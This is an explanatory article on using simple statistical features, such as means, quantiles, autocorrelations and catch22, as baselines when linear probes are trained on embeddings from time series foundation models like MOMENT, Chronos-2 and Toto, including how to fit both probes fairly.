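# Simple statistical features as baselines for probing learned representations

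## Probes, embeddings and the question a baseline answers

Probing is a method for studying the internal representations of a trained neural network. A researcher runs inputs through the network with its weights frozen, records the vector that the network computes for each input (the embedding), and trains a small classifier or regressor, the probe, to predict some property of the input from that vector. The method spread through research on language models, where the property might be the tense of a sentence's main verb. In a time series, it might be a rising trend or a change in variance. Whether a good probe score is evidence that the network has learned something about the property depends on how well a probe would have done without the network. One way to find out with little computation is to use a feature baseline, which is the same kind of probe trained on a handful of statistics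 of the raw input, such as its mean, quantiles and autocorrelations.

### From a window of data to one vector

A time series foundation model is a large model that its developers pretrain once on many time series and that other people then reuse on new series and tasks. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, contrast this with the older practice of fitting a separate model to each series or each dataset. Four of these models matter here:

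- Chronos-2, from Amazon, forecasts single series or groups of related ones. The longer paper by Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), also titled *Chronos-2*, puts it at 120 million parameters.
- MOMENT, which Goswami, Szafer and colleagues (2024) introduced in *MOMENT*, learns by reconstructing masked stretches of a series.
- TOTEM turns a series into discrete tokens with a convolutional encoder and a learned codebook, as Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) describe it in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*.
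- Toto, from the monitoring company Datadog, forecasts telemetry: CPU load, memory use, request latency and the other measurements that engineers collect from running computer systems. Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025), in *This Time is Different*, give it 151 million parameters. *Toto 2.0* (2026) describes a successor family of up to 2.5 billion, but the probing work covered here used the first version.

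MOMENT's middle size, Base, is a convenient example. Its input is a window of 512 consecutive values. The model first applies instance normalisation, subtracting the window's mean from every value and dividing by the window's standard deviation. It then cuts the window into 64 non-overlapping patches of 8 values, and a linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve transformer layers then each update all 64 vectors, using attention to mix information between patches, without changing the number or length of the vectors. Each layer therefore outputs 64 by 768 numbers, or 49,152 in all, far more than the 512 input values.

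A probe needs one vector per window, so the researcher pools the table of patch vectors. Mean pooling, which Choi and colleagues used for Chronos-2, averages the patch vectors position by position, which for MOMENT gives a single vector of 768 numbers. The researcher also chooses the layer, so "the embedding" of a series is shorthand for the result of one choice of layer and pooling. In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) had 39 candidate embeddings for every Toto window, from 13 depths in the network and three selections of tokens, always averaged over the parallel series in the window. They chose among the 39 by score on validation data.

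Instance normalisation, which developers use because series come in very different units, also varies from model to model. Chronos-2 adds an inverse hyperbolic sine after the usual subtraction and division, which compresses extreme values. Toto computes the mean and standard deviation for each patch almost entirely from that patch and earlier data, because statistics of the whole series would leak future values into a model that trains by predicting the next patch. Normalisation can also remove information about a series' level. Goswami and colleagues found that MOMENT cannot distinguish vertically shifted series, because a series that hovers around 10 and a copy that hovers around 1,000 become the same input. Statistics computed on the raw series preserve that difference.

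### Training and scoring a linear probe

Most probes are linear. For a label with several classes, the probe computes one score per class as Wz + b, where z is the embedding, and converts the scores to probabilities. This is logistic regression. For a numerical property, the probe predicts a weighted sum of the embedding's entries plus a constant, often fitted with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. A four-class linear probe on a vector of 768 numbers has 3,076 parameters, against roughly 125 million in MOMENT Base. Researchers keep the probe this weak because a stronger one could learn to extract the property itself, and its score would then reveal less about the embedding.

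Classification probes are usually scored by macro-F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores for each class. The F1 of a class is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of windows assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall R is the share of the class's windows that the probe labels correctly. Suppose 90 of 100 test windows are steady and 10 contain a jump, and a probe labels every window steady. Its accuracy is 0.90, but its F1 is 0.95 on steady windows and 0 on jumps, so its macro-F1 is about 0.47.

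For numerical properties, the score is R², which equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the mean. If three windows have true slopes of 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 have a total squared error of 0.5, while predicting 2 each time has a total of 2, so R² is 0.75. Predicting 2 each time gives an R² of 0, and predictions of 3, 2 and 1 give −3. R² has no lower limit, and a negative value means the probe did worse than always predicting the mean.

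### Why the score alone is ambiguous

Mavani and colleagues open with a pair of series from a monitored computer system. One records request latency at intervals of a few seconds, the other disk usage at intervals of a few minutes. A linear probe on a forecaster's hidden states tells them apart. Perhaps the model learned about sampling rate in pretraining. Or perhaps the two series simply look different, for instance because one moves more from step to step, and any classifier on the raw numbers would separate them just as well. The probe score is the same in both cases. (Even a model that does separate them better than the raw input may ignore the distinction when it forecasts. Testing that requires changing the hidden states and watching the output, which no baseline does.)

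The ambiguity is hard to avoid because the model computes the embedding from the window. With the weights fixed, the embedding cannot carry more information about the label than the window does. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the converse point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If an embedding loses nothing of the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a property is easier to read from the embedding than from a simpler comparator, since asking only whether the embedding "contains" the property reveals little. The answer depends on the comparator, and four are in use.

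| Comparator | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled-label floor | The probe trains on randomly permuted labels | What does this procedure score when there is nothing to learn? |
| Random-initialisation baseline | The network keeps its architecture but has untrained weights | Did pretraining help, or is the architecture enough? |
| Feature baseline | Hand-crafted statistics of the raw input replace the embedding | Would a few simple summaries do as well? |
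| Raw-window model | A model trained from scratch on the window replaces both embedding and probe | How well can a model learn the label from the window and the labelled examples alone? |

Mavani and colleagues ran all four on Toto. For the floor, they trained the probe on shuffled labels and scored it against the true ones. That probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.486 on a two-way sampling-rate label, so a score of 0.5 on that label is barely better than training on shuffled labels.

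The random-initialisation baseline can score surprisingly well because an untrained transformer still scales its input, splits it into patches and mixes them, and a random mixture preserves much of the information in the input. Their version kept Toto's patching and input scaling, so neither can explain a gap between it and the pretrained model.

The feature baseline was a linear probe on six statistics of the last 64 observations: mean, standard deviation, share of zeros, mean absolute value, maximum absolute value, and the spread between parallel series. Of the four comparators, this is the easiest to interpret when it ties with the embedding, because the researcher can list exactly which statistics were sufficient to match it.

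The raw-window models were three neural networks and a gradient-boosted tree. The tree used 15 engineered features, so it is really a nonlinear feature baseline. Comparing these models with a probe is uneven because they are nonlinear but learn from at most 500 labelled series, while the probe is linear but uses a network pretrained on an enormous corpus. When the embedding wins, the window may still carry the label in a form that these models failed to learn from so few examples, as Mavani and colleagues note. When it loses, we can conclude more firmly that the window carried the label and the linear probe could not get it from the embedding. Toto's embedding won on some labels and lost on others.

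### Where the baselines came from

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks for sentence embeddings and tested several simple baselines on them. These included a classifier that used only sentence length, averages of pretrained word vectors, and probes on encoders with random weights. Another baseline was a naive Bayes classifier on TF-IDF scores, which count how often a word occurs in a text and discount words that occur in many texts. This classifier identified the tense of the main verb correctly 77.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, even though no target verb form appeared in both training and test sentences. It could do so because verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense, so the other verbs indicate the tense of the main one.

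Hewitt and Liang designed a control task to test how much a probe can memorise. It gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 97.2 on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one small hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task came with much more capacity to memorise. The control task is a harsher test than the shuffled-label floor, because shuffled labels follow no rule that could carry over to the test set. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controlled baselines but argues that random labels fixed by word make a rather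 trivial task, which a pure memoriser solves best and which does not resemble natural language.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control gives each position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the true labels within each position. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control in all 50 cases.

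Simple input features can also nearly match probes of current language models. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) probed five models of 7 to 31 billion parameters for whether an exam question came from a "knowledge" subject such as anatomy or a "reasoning" subject such as formal logic. The probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 to 0.81 on subjects held out of training. They then computed TF-IDF scores for short runs of characters in the prompt, reduced both these scores and the hidden states to 64 numbers, and fitted the same classifier to each. The hidden states scored only 0.017 to 0.070 higher, and the difference was not statistically significant in any of the five models. Differences in wording between subjects were therefore nearly enough to match the hidden states, although a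 test on 16 subjects could have missed a moderate real difference.

### Probing time series for concepts

Two studies from 2025 probed time series models for trend, periodicity and similar concepts, and neither used any of the four comparators.

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, trained linear probes at every layer and patch of MOMENT's large version to separate, among other pairs, constant series from sinusoids. They compared the results across layers and patches. The constant series were flat lines and the sinusoids had an amplitude of 50, with no noise in either. The raw standard deviation is exactly 0 for the constant series and about 35 for the sinusoids, so a single threshold on it would separate them without error. The separability on its own is weak evidence that the model learned anything. This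 does not undermine the paper's other main result, that adding a vector to the hidden states made a flat output periodic.

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, ran a harder test. They generated series from seven concepts and trained linear probes to recover the underlying parameters, such as the slope of a trend or the coefficient φ in x(t) = φ·x(t−1) + noise, which governs how strongly each value depends on the one before. They compared layers, and also compared MOMENT with Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2. Probes could read most concepts as early as the second transformer layer. But the correlation between neighbouring values in the raw window is a standard estimate of φ, and a least-squares line estimates the slope, so it is unclear how much the second layer added. The paper reports mean squared error, which makes this harder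 to judge because it depends on each parameter's units and range and, unlike R², has no fixed value that indicates a useless probe.

Choi and colleagues probed for some of the same properties a few months later and did include feature baselines. One used summary statistics such as quantiles, standard deviation and kurtosis, and a second added differences, slope and autocorrelations.

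## How the features are computed and what each can detect

Choi and colleagues used two baselines. The smaller one contains only order-free statistics, which stay the same when the time points in a window are shuffled. The larger one adds order-dependent statistics, which change. For example, the window (2, 4, 3, 5, 9, 11, 10, 12) averages 3.5 over its first four steps and 10.5 over its last four. Reordered as (2, 12, 3, 11, 4, 10, 5, 9), the same values alternate between low and high, and both halves average 7.

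### Formulas and a worked window

Let x(1), …, x(n) be the values in the window, m their mean, and d(t) = x(t) − m the deviation at time t. The quantile Q(p) is the value at position 1 + p(n − 1) in the sorted list, interpolated between neighbours if that position is not a whole number. The n − 1 first differences are Δ(t) = x(t+1) − x(t). Variances here divide by the number of values. Some software divides by one less, which would give a standard deviation of 3.93 instead of 3.67.

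| Statistic | Formula | Original | Reordered | Add c to every value | Multiply every value by a > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, m | Σx(t) / n | 7 | 7 | rises by c | multiplied by a |
| Median | Q(0.5) | 7 | 7 | rises by c | multiplied by a |
| Interquartile range | Q(0.75) − Q(0.25) | 6.5 | 6.5 | same | multiplied by a |
| Standard deviation, s | √(Σd(t)² / n) | 3.67 | 3.67 | same | multiplied by a |
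| Skewness | Σd(t)³ / (n·s³) | 0 | 0 | same | same |
| Excess kurtosis | Σd(t)⁴ / (n·s⁴) − 3 | −1.66 | −1.66 | same | same |
| Mean of first differences | ΣΔ(t) / (n − 1) | 1.43 | 1.00 | same | multiplied by a |
| Standard deviation of first differences | the formula for s, applied to Δ(t) | 1.68 | 7.21 | same | multiplied by a |
| Regression slope | Σ(t − t̄)·d(t) / Σ(t − t̄)², where t̄ is the mean time | 1.52 | 0.33 | same | multiplied by a |
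| Autocorrelation at lag k, r(k) | Σd(t)·d(t+k) / Σd(t)², with the upper sum running to n − k | 0.61 (k = 1) | −0.85 (k = 1) | same | same |

The main entries are easy to check by hand. The deviations from the mean are −5, −3, −4, −2, 2, 4, 3 and 5. Their squares add up to 108, so the variance is 108/8 = 13.5 and the standard deviation s is 3.67. Their fourth powers average 244.5, so the excess kurtosis is 244.5/13.5² − 3 = −1.66. The seven products of neighbouring deviations add up to 66, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is 66/108 = 0.61. In the reordered window, every neighbouring pair has opposite signs, the products add up to −92, and the autocorrelation is −92/108 = −0.85.

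The last two columns matter because instance normalisation shifts and then rescales its input. This changes the mean and standard deviation but not the skewness, kurtosis or autocorrelation. A baseline that uses the mean or standard deviation may therefore be using information that the model never received.

### What the order-free statistics pick up

The mean and the quantiles separate classes that have different levels, and the standard deviation and interquartile range separate classes that have different spread. The median and interquartile range are more robust to outliers. If the last value in the window were 120 instead of 12, the mean would rise from 7 to 20.5 and the standard deviation from 3.67 to 37.7, while the median and interquartile range would not change. For the same reason, they can miss a rare spike that distinguishes a faulty machine from a healthy one. The maximum, or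 a quantile close to it, would detect the spike.

Skewness responds to a long tail on one side, as in a latency series with occasional very slow requests. It is 0 in the example because the values are symmetric around the mean, even though they fall into two clumps.

Excess kurtosis reveals clumps in the values. It is 0 for a normal distribution, positive when a few values lie far out, and negative when almost none do. Without noise, a jump between two equally long levels gives −2, the lowest possible value, and a long straight ramp gives about −1.2. A long window of noise whose standard deviation is 1 in the first half and 3 in the second gives about +1.9. Each of these changes over time alters the histogram, so features that ignore order can signal that a window contains a change, but not when it happened. They can also give false signals, since a window that alternates between two levels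 at every step gives −2 as well. Because kurtosis uses fourth powers, a few extreme values dominate it, which makes it unreliable in short windows.

### What the order-dependent statistics add

The standard deviation of first differences measures roughness from one step to the next. It is more than four times as large in the reordered window as in the original. The regression slope measures trend by fitting a straight line, whatever the shape of the data. The original window has a slope of 1.52 even though it contains a jump rather than a ramp, and a symmetric rise and fall would have a slope of 0.

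Autocorrelation compares a window with a copy of itself k steps later. A positive value at lag 1 means neighbouring values tend to be similar, and a peak at lag 24 in hourly data suggests a daily cycle. A baseline with only the first few lags will tend to miss that cycle, which looks much like slow drift over three hours. A change in level can also inflate autocorrelation. Subtracting each half's mean from the original window lowers the lag-1 value from 0.61 to −0.58, so the jump accounts for all of the apparent persistence.

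Autocorrelation is the same whether a series runs forwards or backwards, so it cannot distinguish a slow rise and sudden drop from a sudden rise and slow drop. Cubed differences can distinguish them because large rises and large drops count with opposite signs. *Highly comparative feature-based time-series classification* (Fulcher and Jones, 2014) describes a dataset of industrial transients in which one such feature, computed at lag 3, was enough to classify 99% of the test series into four classes.

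Skewness, kurtosis and autocorrelation all divide by the spread of the values in the window. A counter that reads 0 throughout therefore gives 0/0, and the researcher has to choose a value to use instead.

### Two redundancies

The mean of first differences depends only on the first and last values in the window, because the intermediate values cancel when we add up the steps. It equals (last value − first value)/(n − 1), which in the example is (12 − 2)/7 = 1.43. This makes it a poor estimate of a trend. With independent noise and windows of 128 points, the default length that Choi and colleagues used, its variance is about 22 times that of the regression slope, which uses every point.

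The second redundancy is approximate. Expanding the squared differences gives

ΣΔ(t)² = 2Σd(t)² − d(1)² − d(n)² − 2Σd(t)·d(t+1).

If the two end terms are small and the average step is close to 0, dividing by the number of points gives

variance of first differences ≈ 2 × variance × (1 − r(1)).

This approximation gives 50 for the reordered window, where the true value is 52. For the original window it gives 10.5, but the true value is 2.8. The error is larger there because both end values are far from the mean, and a window of eight points is short enough for them to matter. The approximation improves with longer windows unless the series is so smooth that r(1) is close to 1.

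Once a feature set includes the standard deviation and the lag-1 autocorrelation, the spread of the differences adds little new information. It may still raise a linear probe's score, because it is computed by multiplying those two features. A linear probe can only add them, so without this feature it would have to approximate the product.

### From two features to thousands

The smallest set in use contains only the mean and standard deviation. Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023) trained a linear classifier on this set in *Never a Dull Moment*, because neither feature contains information about time order that the classifier could use. Both features depend on how the data were measured. Moving a camera closer to the person it films can change the mean and standard deviation of the recorded hand positions, so a classifier that relied on them may fail on the new recordings.

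Fulcher and Jones mention an early set of eight features that Nanopoulos and colleagues used to classify control-chart patterns. The set contains the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of a series, and the same four statistics of its first differences. Only the statistics of the differences depend on the order of the values in the series.

The six-statistic baseline that Mavani and colleagues ran on Toto is between these two in size. Four of its features describe level, spread or magnitude. In telemetry, the share of zeros can identify a service that is idle most of the time. The spread between parallel series is the standard deviation of their means. It is exactly 0 when the window holds a single series, so it partly indicates how many series there are.

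The six features are computed from the last patch of the input, and shuffling the time points within that patch does not change them. The patch covers the last 64 of the 1,024 observations that Toto receives, and the last 8 of 512 for MOMENT. When the embedding beats this baseline, the advantage could come from time order or from the observations before the patch, and the comparison cannot separate the two. The gradient-boosted tree in the same study is a broader check because it adds six spectral and three autocorrelation features computed over the full context.

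Stats-LR, the smaller baseline in the study by Choi and colleagues, is a logistic regression on these order-free features:

- quantiles, minimum, maximum, range and interquartile range
- mean, absolute mean, root mean square and "mean square root"
- standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis

Stats+Dynamics-LR adds six order-dependent features:

- mean and standard deviation of first differences
- slope of a linear regression
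- autocorrelation at lags 1, 2 and 3

The paper names the features but doesn't give formulas or quantile levels. Anyone rebuilding the set has to choose the quantiles and decide, for example, whether "absolute mean" is the mean of the absolute values or the absolute value of the mean. Some features can also be computed from others. The range is the maximum minus the minimum, so it adds nothing for a linear probe that already has both. The root mean square is √(m² + s²), where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation.

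None of the six added features compares the spread in one part of the window with the spread in another, although one of the study's four classes is a change of variance halfway through the window. The larger baseline may therefore understate how well simple order-dependent features could detect that class.

### How catch22 came to have 22 features

Researchers chose the sets above by hand. Lubba, Sethi and colleagues (2019), in *catch22*, instead let performance on 93 classification datasets, with 147,198 series between them, do most of the choosing. They started from 7,658 features in a library called hctsa and reduced them in stages:

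1. They removed 766 features that depend on the mean or variance of the series, because nearly all of the datasets were already normalised. They also removed 2,101 that often failed to return a real number, for instance because the series were too short. This left 4,791.
2. They trained a decision tree on each remaining feature alone, for every dataset, and compared its accuracy with that of trees trained on shuffled labels. Across all the datasets, 145 features did no better than chance.
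3. They divided each feature's accuracy on a dataset by the average over all features on that dataset, so that easy datasets would not dominate. They kept the 710 features whose average was more than one standard deviation above the mean.
4. They grouped features whose accuracies rose and fell together across the 93 datasets, with a correlation above 0.8 between every pair in a group. This produced 22 groups.
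5. They took one feature from each group, usually the most accurate. In six groups they chose a simpler one that did nearly as well.

Redundancy in this procedure means success on the same tasks, which is not the same as having similar formulas. The result covers a wide range of properties:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Distribution (2) | Most common value in a 5-bin histogram; the same with 10 bins |
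| Simple temporal statistics (3) | Longest run above the mean; timing of extreme events above the mean; timing of those below it |
| Linear autocorrelation (5) | Lag at which autocorrelation first falls to 1/e; its first minimum; power in the lowest fifth of frequencies; centre of the power spectrum; error when the mean of three values predicts the next |
| Nonlinear autocorrelation (3) | Average cubed difference; mutual information between the series and a delayed copy; the first minimum of that information as the delay grows |
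| Successive differences (5) | Share of steps above 0.04 standard deviations; longest run of decreases; entropy of pairs of successive symbols after coding the values as three letters; change in correlation length after differencing; an exponential fit to distances between successive points in a two-dimensional embedding |
| Fluctuation analysis (2) | Two measures of how fluctuations grow with the time scale |
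| Others (2) | A statistic of transitions between three symbols; a measure of periodicity |

Only the two histogram features ignore the order of the values. According to catch22's *Feature Overview Table*, the software computes all 22 features after subtracting the series' mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so they carry no information about level or spread. This follows from the first stage of the selection. But Henderson and colleagues later found that mean and standard deviation beat chance on more than half of a larger version of the same archive, so its series were less consistently normalised than the selection assumed. Many users add the two statistics back, giving a set known as catch24. *Beyond Mean Frametime* (2026), on frame timing in virtual and augmented reality, compares catch22 and catch24 with mean and standard deviation alone. It also tests a 26-feature set that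 adds two outlier measures.

Catch22+ restores more of the information that normalisation removes. In *MantisV2*, Feofanov, Wen and colleagues (2026) cut the raw series into eight non-overlapping patches and added the mean and standard deviation of each to catch22, giving 38 features (22 + 16) for a single series. On the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled time series, the patch statistics raised average accuracy by 3.58 points over catch22, compared with 0.75 points from adding only the global mean and standard deviation.

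Together, the patch means and standard deviations record where in the window each level occurred, although each one ignores the order of values within its patch. With two patches, the original example has means of 3.5 and 10.5, and the reordered one has 7 and 7. The patch statistics also determine the global ones. The global mean is the average of the patch means, and the global variance is the average patch variance plus the variance of the patch means, which is 1.25 + 12.25 = 13.5 in the original example. So most of the 3.58 points probably came from the position of levels and spreads within the series, which global statistics cannot record. Eight patch means are a very coarse copy of the series, and they stay informative even in datasets that are already normalised, where the global mean and standard deviation are constant.

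hctsa is the largest of these feature sets. Fulcher and Jones worked with a database of more than 9,000 operations, each of which turns a time series into one number. The operations include entropy measures, wavelet methods, and the parameters and errors of fitted statistical models. Many are the same method with different settings, and by one estimate about 1,000 are conceptually distinct. According to *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022), the packaged hctsa software computes more than 7,700 features, is slow, and needs a Matlab licence.

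### Choosing between a readable set and a strong one

Using a decision tree on all the features in each set at once, Lubba and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 71.7% for catch22 and 77.2% for the full set of 4,791 features across the 93 datasets. On a series of 10,000 points, catch22 took under half a second to compute, and the full set took about 300 seconds. The loss in accuracy is much larger on some tasks, such as EthanolLevel, where accuracy fell from 50.2% with the full set to 31.8% with catch22.

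Catch22 and full hctsa also assign similar distances between series. *CompEngine* (2019), which describes an online library of time series, reports a correlation of 0.77 between the distances the two feature sets give for pairs of series. A label could still depend on something that only one of the sets captures.

catch22 has an advantage as a baseline on the archive used to select its features, because they were chosen for performing well on those datasets. It may not have that advantage on telemetry or EEG. The archive's series are also short, about 500 points on average. Most of the 145 features that scored at chance measure complex dynamics in long recordings, and a selection made on long recordings might have kept some of them.

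The better baseline depends on which result the researcher wants to be able to interpret. If the mean and standard deviation perform as well as an embedding, the result is nearly explained, because the classes differ in level or spread and a plot of the two numbers shows it. If it takes thousands of features to match the embedding, the result shows that known statistics suffice but does not show which ones. The large set is more useful when the embedding performs better, because outperforming Catch22+ rules out many more simple explanations than outperforming two numbers, which is only weak evidence that the embedding captures anything sophisticated.

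With 4,791 features and 500 labelled series, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of the training data perfectly, even a random one, so the outcome depends heavily on regularisation or feature selection. Fulcher and Jones added one feature at a time, always the one that most improved accuracy on the training data, and stopped when the improvement fell below 3%. This left few enough features to examine individually. But because the search used the labels, a fair test of the selected features requires data not used in the search.

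Hand-crafted features are not always faster to compute than learned ones, and a model may already use them as input. In the timing test by Feofanov and colleagues, their small pretrained model ran about as fast as Catch22+. The companion paper *Mantis* (Feofanov, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose input includes first differences and the means and standard deviations of 32 patches. A baseline built from these features therefore tests what the rest of the network adds.

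### Why nested sets are informative

Stats+Dynamics-LR includes all the features in Stats-LR, which ignore time order, and adds features that depend on it. Both use the same kind of probe, so any improvement over Stats-LR comes from the added features and measures how much a task benefits from time order. In the test by Choi and colleagues, the added features raised macro-F1 by 0.016 when the shifts were strong and by 0.116 when they were a quarter as strong.

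The reordered window shows why the step can be small even for a task about time. Suppose one class contains jumps like those in the original window and the other contains steady noise. Kurtosis alone may separate them, in which case the order-dependent features will add little. If the second class instead contains windows that alternate between the same two levels, the histograms become identical. Every order-free feature then fails, but lag-1 autocorrelation separates the classes easily. The size of the step therefore depends on which classes the researcher chose as well as on the property itself.

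The gain in score from the order-free set to the larger set also depends on which order-dependent features the larger set contains. A gain of zero means that slope, differences and three autocorrelations did not help. Patch statistics or a time-reversal feature still might, so the gain is better read as a lower limit on the value of time order. To check that a positive gain comes from time order, a researcher can shuffle the time points within every window, recompute the features and refit both probes. The order-free scores will not change, and any advantage the larger set keeps must come from something other than time order.

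Other nested pairs can be used to test slightly different things. Henderson and colleagues compared the mean and standard deviation with those two plus catch22. Most of the added features depend on time order, but the two histogram features do not. For EEG, where the usual features are the power in standard frequency bands, a pair could start with total power and add its division among the bands. Once the mean is removed, total power is the variance, which does not depend on time order. Its division among frequencies does, because the power spectrum and the autocorrelations at all lags determine each other.

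## Fitting the two probes so that the comparison is fair

A feature baseline can lose because its features lack the information, or because the researcher fitted its probe badly. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, show how large the second effect can be. They probed a pretrained EEG encoder for seizures before and after extra training on unlabelled recordings. When every probe trained for a fixed ten epochs, the extra training seemed to add 21.1 points of ROC-AUC under one recipe and 21.5 under another. (ROC-AUC is the probability, here in percent, that a probe scores a random seizure window above a random normal one, so guessing gives 50.) When they kept the same embeddings but gave both probes the same search over training settings, the gains fell to 2.4 and 3.1 points, and the intervals around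 them included zero.

### Splitting and scaling

Both probes should train, validate and test on the same windows, and no series should contribute windows to both training and test. Two windows from one server share a typical level and noise pattern, so a probe that recognises the server can repeat its label without learning the property. An embedding with hundreds of dimensions probably identifies individual series better than twenty statistics do, so this leakage would favour the embedding. Mavani and colleagues took up to four windows from each series and assigned whole series to training, validation or test.

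In medical data, all of a patient's data should stay on the same side of the split. At least 14 papers use a split of the CHB-MIT seizure recordings that puts case chb01 in training and case chb21 in validation. Johny and Sankoorikal point out that both cases come from the same person.

Next, the researcher standardises each feature and each embedding dimension by computing its mean and standard deviation over the training windows and using them to rescale all the windows, as Henderson and colleagues did. Including test windows in the calculation would leak information about them. Unlike instance normalisation, this step preserves differences in level and spread between windows.

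Scaling matters because regularisation penalises large weights. Suppose mean latency has a standard deviation of 100 across windows and lag-1 autocorrelation has one of 0.1. To influence the prediction equally, autocorrelation needs a weight 1,000 times as large, which makes its squared penalty a million times as large. Without scaling, autocorrelation would therefore have almost no effect on the prediction. The ECG paper *Position* (2026) treats whether to standardise as another setting to choose on validation data.

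### The same classifier and the same search

Changing the classifier can change how representations rank. In *geo-eval-harness* (2026), a comparison of satellite-image models, one model had an average rank of 5.9 with a nearest-neighbour classifier and 13.1 with a linear probe. Another model's average rank went from 32.8 to 15.8 with the same change. If the embedding and the features are given different classifiers, the gap between their scores reflects the difference in classifier as well as the difference in representation.

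Both sides also need a search over regularisation strength. Logistic regression with a squared penalty minimises

½‖W‖² + C × (total training loss),

where W holds the weights, so a small C means a strong penalty. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) tries nine values of C from 10⁻⁵ to 10³ and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. If the best value is at the edge of the grid, the researcher should widen the grid. Johny and Sankoorikal widened theirs once, and 864 of the 1,010 selected fits were still at an edge. As a check, they ran logistic regression to convergence in two of the settings, and it showed no clear gain from the extra training either.

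Using the same fixed C for both probes isn't quite fair. Mavani and colleagues fixed C at 1, as did Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*. Mavani and colleagues tested MOMENT with about 1,250 training windows and embeddings of 768 numbers. A linear classifier on d numbers can fit nearly any two-way labelling of n points when n is well below 2(d + 1), which is 1,538 here. The embedding probe can therefore fit pure noise and needs a strong penalty, whereas C hardly affects a probe on six statistics, which can't fit noise. Fixing C at 1 probably understates the embedding's performance, so its wins in the study by Mavani and colleagues are more reliable evidence than its ties.

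*GENEB* (2026) found that changing C moved the scores of genomic models but mostly preserved their order. This is only partly reassuring, because *GENEB* compared only embeddings, and a set of six statistics differs from an embedding much more than two embeddings differ from each other.

### Few labels favour the features

A four-class linear probe has 84 parameters when fitted to twenty features and 3,076 when fitted to the embedding from MOMENT Base. The larger probe overfits when there are few labels, but with many labels it can use directions in the embedding that have no counterpart among the twenty features.

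Jain, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Big Models, Small Gains*, give an example in which both feature sets have more dimensions. They classified smartphone motion recordings into six activities, using either an embedding from the small forecasting model Reverso or the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each of eight segments per channel. With nine channels, the embedding has 9,216 dimensions and the statistical baseline has 288.

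| Share of training labels used | Accuracy, segment statistics | Accuracy, Reverso embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 80 recordings) | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 75.9% | 81.3% |
| 100% | 82.9% | 87.3% |

As the share of labels rises from 1% to 10%, the winner changes even though both representations stay the same. The embedding improved relative to the statistics on all six of the study's datasets, but the winner changed only on this one. Reverso also rescales each channel and loses its amplitude, so the number of labels is not the only difference. A result with one number of labels may not hold with another, so it is better to plot both scores against the number of labels.

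Another option is to project both feature sets down to the same number of dimensions, as Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad did. The projection must use only the training data, and it may discard a direction that carries information about the label. *RocketPFN* (2026) avoids projection by giving the baseline fewer dimensions than the models, comparing 200 random convolutional features with embeddings of 256 to 1,024 dimensions under the same classifier. The random features won on 64 to 77 of 103 datasets, depending on the model, and this advantage cannot be due to having more features.

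### Trees make a stronger opponent

A random forest averages many decision trees, while boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Unlike a linear probe, both can split on the same feature at several thresholds and use one feature differently depending on the value of another.

In the study of Toto, boosted trees on 15 features reached a macro-F1 of 0.498 on metric type, against 0.347 for the linear probe on six statistics. On domain, the scores were 0.482 and 0.371. Some of the improvement may come from the nine extra features rather than from the trees, but Mavani and colleagues did not fit a linear probe to all 15, which would have tested this.

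A random forest does not always beat a linear classifier. When Jain and colleagues replaced a ridge classifier with a random forest on an extended set of Reverso features, accuracy with 1% of the labels rose from 70.1% to 81.0% on the motion data but fell from 62.3% to 54.6% on insect sounds. The most informative design fits both classifiers to both the statistical features and the learned representation, so that neither is the only one tested with a nonlinear classifier.

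### Why a linear probe cannot use a signed feature

Suppose the task is to tell windows with a trend from windows without one, and the only feature is the regression slope b. Upward trends have b = 1, downward trends b = −1, and flat windows b = 0. A linear probe computes wb + c and predicts "trend" when the result is positive. It classifies both kinds of trend correctly only if w + c > 0 and −w + c > 0. Adding these gives 2c > 0, so c is positive. Since c is the score of a flat window, the probe also classifies flat windows as trends.

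If half the windows are flat and a quarter trend each way, the probe can reach at most 75% accuracy, by misclassifying every window that trends in one direction. With |b| as the feature, a threshold of 0.5 classifies every window correctly. The same argument applies to probes with more classes, because the difference between any two class scores is also linear.

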